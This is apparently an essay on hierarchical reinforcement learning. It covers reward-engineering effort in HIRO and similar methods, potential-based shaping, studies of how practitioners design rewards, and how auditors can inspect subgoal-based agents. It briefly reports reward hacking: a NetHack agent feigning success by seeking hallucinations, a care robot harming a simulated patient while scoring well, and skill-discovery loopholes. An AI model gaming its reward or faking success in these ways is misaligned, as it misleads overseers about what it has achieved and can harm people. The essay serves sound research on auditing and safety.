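| Goal variables | 15 positional readings of the ant; velocities left out |
| Ranges, and how the team chose them | ±10 for x and y, ±0.5 for height, ±1 for orientation, joint limits from the model file; described as approximate, with no derivation |
| Intrinsic reward | Minus the Euclidean distance to the subgoal; scale 1.0 |
| Inputs hidden from either level | x and y hidden from the lower level, according to the later 2018 paper |
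| Subgoal interval | Not stated; 10 steps according to the 2019 study |
| Discount | 0.99 at both levels, applied once per decision |
| Number of options | Does not apply |
| Settings tried before the final ones | Not stated for HIRO; three batch sizes for SNN4HRL |
| Choices tested | Reward form, learned goal space, correction of old experience, relabelling, training the lower level in advance |
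| Choices not tested | Ranges, subgoal interval, hidden inputs |
| Tasks and seeds | 4 tasks, all with the same ant; 10 seeds, with both levels trained together |
| Tasks held out from tuning | None stated |
| Scores | Best policy in 10 million steps; 50 episodes per evaluation |
| Meaning of ± | Labelled standard error; probably standard deviation |
| Computing time | Not stated in processor-hours |
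| Differences between paper and code | None stated for HIRO |

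## Whether reward-engineering effort is removed, reduced or moved

A long list of settings doesn't necessarily mean a lot of work, since a designer may copy most of them from an earlier project and never change them. A single reward formula, on the other hand, can take dozens of attempts. To test whether a hierarchy saves effort, one has to count four things:

- **Decisions:** how many settings a person has to choose.
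- **Task knowledge:** how much they must know about the task to choose each setting well.
- **Trials:** how many values they try before settling on one.
- **Carry-over:** how much of the work they can reuse on the next task.

The total design effort for N tasks is roughly F + N·v, where F is the work done once and v is the work repeated for each task. A hierarchy removes effort if F and v are both close to zero, and reduces it if the total is lower than for a flat agent. It moves effort if the total stays about the same but people spend it on choosing goal spaces and intervals instead of designing rewards.

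Whether a hierarchy reduces reward-engineering effort can depend on the number of tasks. Suppose a flat agent needs 8 hours of reward design per task, while a hierarchy needs 40 hours once and 2 hours per task. The flat agent takes less work for up to six tasks (48 hours against 52 for six), and the hierarchy takes less for seven or more (54 hours against 56 for seven).

### A ledger for the ant maze

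The plain flat agent in the HIRO paper trained on the same environment reward as HIRO and made almost no progress. A useful comparison therefore needs a flat agent with a better reward, such as minus the remaining distance along the corridor. The test target is 16 units from the start in a straight line but 48 units along the middle of the corridor. Every step in the right direction shortens the corridor distance, so the ant can make progress without its reward ever falling. Nachum and colleagues don't report testing such a reward, so the flat column below lists what an engineer would have to supply, which may not be enough.

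| Item | Flat agent with a shaped reward | HIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Random points in a square around the maze | The same |
| Environment reward | Minus the distance along the corridor | Minus the straight-line distance |
| Map of the maze | Needed to compute the reward | Not needed |
| Goal variables | None | 15 positional readings |
| Ranges | None | One limit for each reading |
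| Lower level's reward | None | Minus the distance to the subgoal |
| Subgoal interval | None | 10 steps |
| Hidden inputs | None | x and y, hidden from the lower level |
| Correction of old experience | None | Ten candidates and their spread |
| Discount, reward scale, exploration noise | One of each | One of each per level |

HIRO needs nine more choices than the flat agent, even if the fifteen ranges count as one. But the flat agent needs a map, which is much more specific to the task than anything in HIRO's column, and a new maze would require a new map. For the push task, the engineer would also have to write into the reward that the route opens only after the ant has moved the block. HIRO used the same settings for both tasks. It therefore requires more decisions but less task knowledge, and more of the work can be reused on a new task. Nobody has reported the number of trials for either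 column.

The choice of training targets helps both agents. According to the appendix by Nachum and colleagues, the program draws each target uniformly from a square 24 units wide. The corridor fills seven of the square's nine blocks, so about 22% of the targets lie inside walls. Another 11% lie in the block where the ant starts, so it has some easy targets to practise on before it can get round a corner.

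### The dense reward in HIRO's maze

HIRO's environment reward is the negative of the straight-line distance to the target, so it is already shaped. A reward of 1 for ending within 5 units of the target would have specified the task, but the distance-based reward gives feedback at every step. HIRO's higher level trains on this feedback, so it can learn that one subgoal was better than another long before the ant first reaches the target.

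*Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) ran the published code for HIRO and HAC in a 24-by-24 ant maze with a sparse reward. Neither method reached the goal within 2 million steps, though HIRO might have succeeded with more training, since its original experiments ran for up to 10 million. The paper attributes HIRO's difficulty to its lack of hindsight relabelling. It also reports that HAC had several complex hyperparameters and that the team couldn't get it to work well with either the sparse or the dense reward, which suggests that a method's settings can be hard for newcomers to reuse.

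Later researchers often kept the dense reward. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) uses the same negative-distance reward in its maze, push and fall tasks. Researchers take this reward from the benchmark, as they do with goal spaces.

### Potentials preserve the best policy, but option sets may not

Mistakes in a reward and mistakes in a hierarchy can have different consequences. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to add shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

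R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof:

1. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].
2. Every state between the first and the last contributes the same amount once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
3. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀).
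4. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the target, the ant starts 16 units away and γ = 0.99. If the ant stands still, it earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−16) + 16 = 0.16 per step, for a discounted total of 16 over an endless episode. If it walks to the target and stays there, its discounted total is also 16. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

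The same paper states the converse, that pot1ential-based shaping is the only transition-based shaping, apart from rescaling the reward, that provides the guarantee for all environment dynamics and rewards. HIRO's distance reward doesn't have this form, because it depends on how far away the ant is at each step instead of on the change in potential. Under this reward, an agent with a short enough horizon would do better to wait beside the wall than to take the corridor.

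Potentials still take work to design. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that their usefulness depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the environment reward. If the estimates start at zero, the reward of 0.16 makes standing still look attractive. Adding 16 to every potential reduces that reward to zero without changing which states the designer prefers. Attempts to extend the guarantee can also fail. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential-based one. Other researchers showed in 2022 that this method could change the best policy.

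A set of options has no such guarantee. For example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5. It can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 for every step that ends on square 3. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to walk to square 3 and stay there, for a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

Now suppose the agent can choose only between two options, "go to the left end" and "go to the right end", and each runs until the agent gets there. The best it can do is walk back and forth, landing on square 3 every fourth step. This is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.6, and more training can't improve it. A goal space that contained only the two end squares would have the same effect if each subgoal lasted until the agent reached it. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning* gives a bound on losses of this kind.

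A flat agent with a badly chosen potential, say 100 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere, might waste a lot of time at the wrong end. Its best policy would still be to stay on square 3, and it could learn this with enough exploration.

Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions can always represent the best policy, so adding them to the higher level's choices would fix the corridor problem. They also explain why people accept the risk of relying on ready-made skills. A skill for opening doors, for example, saves an agent from learning the motor control, although it may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. In large environments, finding the best policy is often impractical. The flat agent in HIRO's maze could represent the best policy but learned almost nothing.

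### How practitioners design rewards

Designing rewards for flat agents takes so much work that a hierarchy could add many settings and still save effort. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. For the earlier review of learned driving, researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

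Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, work on a small grid task for an hour. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

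Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the score alone. In 53% of cases, the final reward did not encode the task for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant assigned a reward of 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to drink forever. Most participants rated how good each state seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

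The best reward also depended on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, once with a discount of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical. This sensitivity to the discount could be a particular problem for hierarchies, because changing the subgoal interval also changes the higher level's effective horizon. A reward that worked at one interval may need tuning again at another. The study doesn't test this, because it covers only flat agents on a single toy task.

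Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured effort more directly. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips, while the other five saw only the total rewards for each pair. The first group adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the second, and reported a 30% lower workload.

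Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group. The second average has a standard error of 20 points, the same as if one of the five rewards always worked and the other four never did. The result is encouraging for the metric, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The number of adjustments is perhaps more relevant here, since participants needed about 50 tries to set eight weights even with a fixed list of features. That matters for HIRO too, because its fifteen ranges act as weights.

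Language models can now run many of these trials for flat agents. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button and trained an agent on each. The best agent succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Someone still has to configure the system that writes the rewards. The paper's software has more than 300 configurable choices, and of the 30 the team tested, only four clearly helped. However, a combination the team found by searching on four tasks also worked well on others, so this configuration work may carry over to new tasks.

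If an engineer can use these systems to describe a task and have a language model write the reward formula, a hierarchy saves less effort by avoiding that formula. The engineer would still have to check the results, because high-scoring rewards can produce unwanted behaviour. In one simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

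### The dispute over what hierarchies save

Nachum and colleagues come closest to claiming that the effort is removed, writing that their setup "does not require a manual or multi-task design and is fully general". That description is accurate for the lower level's generic reward, but too strong if design includes choosing the ranges of the goal space or shaping the environment reward.

*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* provides the best evidence that reward-engineering effort is moved. In its experiments, HIRO reached only the nearest target once all fifteen readings were weighted equally, so the hand-chosen ranges had been providing some of the guidance that people usually expect from a reward.

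In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) argue that a hierarchical agent needs one reward for choosing subtasks and another for how it carries them out, and that earlier work mostly took such rewards as given. Their system uses a language model to write both rewards from a description of the desired behaviour. But it starts with a set of options, a task reward and a reward for completing each subtask, so people have already made many of the decisions in the ledger.

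The case for reduction rests on reuse. HIRO used the same settings for four tasks, and Director did so across several quite different domains. In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, a robot learned one set of skills and used them for seven tasks. Klissarov and colleagues compare hierarchies to software libraries. A programmer with plenty of time and only one program to write might do best with assembly language, which gives precise control over the hardware, but most programmers use libraries because they write many programs. In terms of the formula above, a library has a large F and a small v.

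Defenders can add that every learner needs some prior assumptions, so finding one in a hierarchy proves little. Klissarov and colleagues similarly argue that a hierarchy's benefits depend on how well its assumptions match the problem. This is a good reply to anyone who counts every setting as a failure, but some assumptions suit a wider range of tasks than others. For example, a goal space that favours position would suit ten different mazes but might fail at balancing a pole.

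For a single ant maze, HIRO seems to move the reward-engineering effort rather than reduce it, because it replaces a map with nine other choices and keeps a shaped reward. For a series of navigation tasks with the same robot, the effort per task probably falls, since the engineer can reuse those choices and would otherwise need a new map each time. Director suggests that effort can also fall outside navigation, although readers can't tell from its published settings how much work went into finding them.

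### Measuring effort side by side

No published study appears to measure human effort in comparable hierarchical and flat projects. Qian and colleagues come close by comparing hierarchical rewards with flat ones, but they judge the rewards by how well the agents' behaviour fits a person's instructions. The settings reported in a paper are a poor substitute for a record of hours because they leave out failed attempts.

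The tools for such a study exist. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people as they designed rewards for several grid environments, either one at a time or all together. Muslimani and colleagues counted adjustments and measured workload with a standard questionnaire. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to a flat or a hierarchical method, give them the same computing budget, and record their hours, changes and training runs until the agent reached a set success rate.

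Each engineer should work on several tasks in a row. The hours spent on later tasks would give an estimate of v, and the extra hours spent on the first would give an estimate of F. If the series started with two mazes and ended with pole balancing, it would also show whether the goal space carried over to a task that depends on different variables.

Such a study would be slow, because engineers may have to wait hours or days for each training run. Muslimani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants immediate feedback on recorded clips and training agents only on the final rewards. That method wouldn't work for a subgoal interval, because the interval's effect on learning appears only during training. Laboratories could get a rougher but faster estimate by counting the discarded runs and changed settings in their own past projects.

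## What an auditor can and cannot see

An auditor reviews an agent without having built it, and may find the design work harder to check when it moves from a reward formula to a goal range or a learned encoder. The auditor can read a reward function line by line. If one line subtracts 100 when a vase falls over, the auditor knows what the designer wanted to prevent. Predicting what the agent will do can still be hard, as Booth and colleagues' study showed with rewards of only four numbers.

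The table compares a written reward with four choices inside a hierarchical agent.

| Item | Where it is stored | What it takes to interpret | Test of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward function | Environment code | Reading the code and working out which behaviour earns most in total | Score recorded episodes, including bad ones |
| Goal encoder | Network weights | Experiments, since the individual weights mean little | Move one object in the observation and measure how much the output changes |
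| Output range | Network code, configuration file or robot model file | The units of each variable and the distance formula | Calculate each variable's share of the distance, then retrain with equal shares |
| Subgoal interval | Configuration file | The robot's speed, the goal range and the discount | Retrain with other intervals and the same horizon |
| Penalty constant | Configuration file or training code | The size of the rewards it competes with | Retrain with the constant at zero and at several times its value |

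The encoder is the hardest part to read but among the easiest to test, because the auditor needs only the trained network and some observations. If moving the vase doesn't change the encoder's output, no subgoal can specify where the vase should be. Even if the output changes, the lower level might give the vase too little weight. A stricter test would distort a goal space that already works, as Dwiel and colleagues did.

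A penalty constant is easy to find and read, but it acts during training, so a finished agent contains only its effects. To measure those effects, the auditor needs the training code and enough compute to run it several times.

### A robot that should leave a vase standing

Suppose a robot has to reach x,y positions without tipping over a vase. It starts at (0, 0), its target is at (6, 0) and the vase stands at (3, 0). The robot moves one unit per step and misses the vase if it goes through (3, 1). The environment reward is −1 for each step until the robot arrives and −100 for tipping the vase. The lower level's reward is minus the robot's distance to the subgoal, and each subgoal lasts ten steps.

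1. The higher level sets (6, 0) as the subgoal.
2. The lower level observes both the subgoal and the vase, so it has the information it needs to go round.
3. On the third step, the robot knocks the vase over. The environment returns −101, which counts only towards the higher level's reward.
4. The lower level's reward for that step is −3, the same as if the vase were still standing.
5. Over the ten steps, the straight route earns the lower level −15 and the detour earns it −16.5, so training favours the straight route.

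Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would change neither of the lower level's totals. If the vase were heavy enough to slow the robot, the lower level would learn to avoid it, but only because it is an obstacle. An auditor who tested the robot with a heavy vase might wrongly conclude that it had learned to be careful.

The higher level receives the penalty and can learn to plan around the vase. If it sets (3, 1) as the first subgoal and (6, 0) as the second, the robot reaches the first in four steps, waits there until step 10 and reaches the second after 14 steps in total. The environment reward is −14 instead of −106. If the vase's position varies between episodes, the higher level also has to observe that position.

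However, the higher level can't make the lower level take the vase into account. If someone moves the vase into the robot's path after the second step, the higher level can't respond until the tenth. Liu and Jing describe the same problem when a subtask becomes a poor choice partway through. If the vase stands in a narrow doorway, the robot may have to pass it slowly, but a subgoal in x and y can't specify a speed.

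The designer could add the vase's tilt to the goal space, so that subgoals can specify an upright vase. If the program measures tilt in radians, a fallen vase has a tilt of 1.57. The straight route then earns −24.6 over ten steps and the detour still earns −16.5, so the lower level should take the detour. If the program measures tilt in full turns, a fallen vase has a tilt of only 0.25. The straight route then earns −16.3, so the lower level is again better off tipping the vase. Both versions have the same list of goal variables, so an auditor who read only the list couldn't tell them apart.

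### Letting the penalty reach the lower level

Many systems besides HIRO separate the two rewards in this way, including the robot-arm system *MGHRL* (2019) and the agent in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Other designs add the subgoal reward to the environment reward, as *Hieros* (2023) describes. Subtasks in Dietterich's MAXQ also keep the original reward alongside their pseudo-rewards. With either design, the lower level would receive the −100 and learn to avoid the vase.

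This doesn't help if the damage happens after the subtask ends. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the example of a room with two exits. A policy trained only to leave the room takes the nearer exit, even if the other is closer to where the agent has to go next. Dietterich calls a policy like this recursively optimal, because each subtask is solved as well as possible when considered alone.

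A safety layer is another option. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a system that replaces the lower level's risky actions with safe ones and trains the higher level to trigger as few replacements as possible. But the layer checks only one step ahead, and a fast robot may need several steps to stop. The layer also depends on an accurate prediction of the next step's cost.

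### Documented cases

Few published experiments show a lower level causing this kind of damage while pursuing its subgoal. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) found very few studies that combined hierarchies with safety constraints, which may be part of the reason.

The closest match to the vase is a simulated kitchen task in *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot has to put a kettle on a tray, fetch a mug and place it beside the kettle. A policy trained only on the current subgoal put the kettle where it left no room for the mug, and the mug then hit the kettle and knocked it off the counter. In another task, the robot dropped a pan into the sink at an angle that left no stable place for a sponge. The evidence consists of frames from individual runs, so we can't tell from it how often these failures happen.

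People had written the kitchen subgoals in a fixed order, so there was no learned higher level to compensate. An auditor could have predicted the problem from the code, since the test for the kettle subgoal checks that the kettle is on the tray but not where on the tray it is. Saxena and colleagues address this by training a single policy on the estimated values of both the current and later subgoals.

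The best measured evidence comes from a full hierarchy, ITES, which extends HRAC. Its higher level avoids unsafe subgoals, and its lower level uses a learned model to check where its actions will lead. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) built an ant maze where each step too close to a wall adds a cost of 1, with a limit of 25 per episode. In an ablation with five seeds, safety at the higher level alone reduced the cost substantially. Adding safety at the lower level reduced the cost further and made it less variable, because the ant could otherwise go too close to a wall on its way to a safe subgoal.

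Gorbov and colleagues also found that the higher level sometimes chose safe subgoals behind an obstacle, which the lower level couldn't easily reach. They added an estimate of total future cost to discourage this. The complete system reached the target in 88% of attempts at an average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3. They describe the cost as within the limit of 25 across seeds. But if 17.3 is the standard deviation over five seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't vary that much. ITES also needs a hand-designed goal representation for each task, which they list as a limitation.

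*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a similar result. Randomly removing road-boundary constraints from the lower level, with probability one half, reduced success in every environment tested.

Loopholes in intrinsic rewards are better documented for methods that discover skills. DIAYN and similar methods reward skills that a second network can tell apart. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that an ant could earn the full reward by holding its joints at a slightly different angle for each skill. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) shows an example in which different trained skills all appear to turn clockwise. Adding noise to the second network's input forces the skills to differ more visibly.

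Rewarding distance travelled is another remedy, but *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) argues that it can also produce trivial behaviour. These loopholes mostly waste skills rather than cause damage. They are hard to find by reading the reward formula, because what counts as a difference depends on a trained network and the observations it receives.

*Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows what can happen when a relevant variable is missing. It ran HIRO's published code on robots that sensed their surroundings with simulated laser scanners, and HIRO performed poorly because it lacked the robot's true x,y position. This failure is easy to notice because the robot doesn't reach its target. In the vase example, the robot arrives on time, so a success rate based on position would not reflect the damage.

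A well-known exploit in NetHack involved a single policy, not a hierarchy. *Motif* (2023) combined an intrinsic reward from a language model with a task reward for finding a character called the Oracle. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the agent sought out hallucinations in the game to feign success. *Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition" because the problem appeared when the two rewards were combined. The same could happen in a hierarchy that adds the environment reward to its lower level's intrinsic reward, so an auditor should test the sum as well as read each part.

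### Whether subgoals make behaviour easier to follow

A hierarchy can also make an agent easier to understand. Klissarov and colleagues compare the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". A person could follow the sequence of skills and correct the agent if it chose the wrong staircase. A flat agent may offer no such intermediate description, even if its reward function is clear. Klissarov and colleagues add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour and abstractions can obscure important details.

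The argument is plausible, but there seems to be no published test of whether people predict or correct hierarchical agents better than flat ones. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) comes fairly close, extracting subgoals such as "get key" and "pass through door" to explain a robot's plan. But it tests the subgoals by rewarding a learning agent for reaching them and counting the episodes the agent needs, which measures how useful they are to a program rather than to people.

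A more direct test would show people recordings of an agent, let half of the people see its subgoals, and ask everyone to predict its next ten steps. The questions should also cover side effects, such as whether the agent will knock over a vase, because seeing the subgoals might help people predict the agent's destination but not its side effects.

A decoded subgoal may not show what the lower level will do. It describes only a destination, and the agent might knock over a vase on the way there. The lower level may also be unable to reach the destination. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017), which presents HAC, warns that an agent may act erratically when its higher level sets a distant subgoal, because the lower level hasn't trained on such subgoals.

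Decoding can add its own errors. Director, for example, decodes subgoals into images, but its lower level earns its reward by matching 1,024 internal numbers. A convincing image may leave out some of what those numbers encode.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the higher level can also learn to compensate for a faulty lower level. If the robot always stops one unit to the left of its subgoal, the higher level could learn to set every subgoal one unit to the right of the target. The robot would reach its targets, but anyone reading the subgoals would expect it to stop somewhere else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the lower level separately. For the vase robot, an auditor could bypass the higher level, set subgoals all over the floor, and record the robot's route and anything it knocks over.

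Corrections may also fail to reach the level that needs them. *MENTOR* (2024) uses human feedback to guide its higher level but argues against giving it to the lower level, where errors in the learned reward could interfere with the task. With this design, a person could steer the robot away from the vase through the higher level but couldn't teach the lower level to avoid it.

### Reward Reports

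An auditor could use documentation to decide where to look. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed documentation for reinforcement learning systems that designers and regulators could use before deployment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the proposal into a template with six sections: system details, the intent of the optimization, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Designers update the report as the system changes and record each revision in a changelog. The worked examples include a chatbot, a game-playing system and a traffic-control project.

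None of the template's questions mentions intrinsic rewards, goal spaces or subgoal intervals, though several are broad enough to cover them. One is about how the designers engineered the reward and scaled its terms. Another is about implementation tricks that have a surprisingly strong effect on performance, such as normalising the observations. HIRO's goal ranges would belong there only if the designers had tested them and knew about the effect. A question on transparency is whether people can understand decisions through "meaningful intermediate quantities", which could prompt a designer to describe the subgoals.

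A designer could accurately answer the reward question for the vase robot by listing the −1 per step and the −100 for tipping, but a reader would probably assume that the whole agent trains on those numbers. The template could prevent this misunderstanding by asking which reward trains each policy and which parts of the environment reward that policy never receives.

The disclosure template for research papers covers more of the agent's internal choices but, unlike Gilbert and colleagues' template, has no entry for known failures or later changes. For example, if an engineer changed the unit for the vase's tilt from radians to full turns, a changelog entry would give an auditor a reason to repeat the tipping test.
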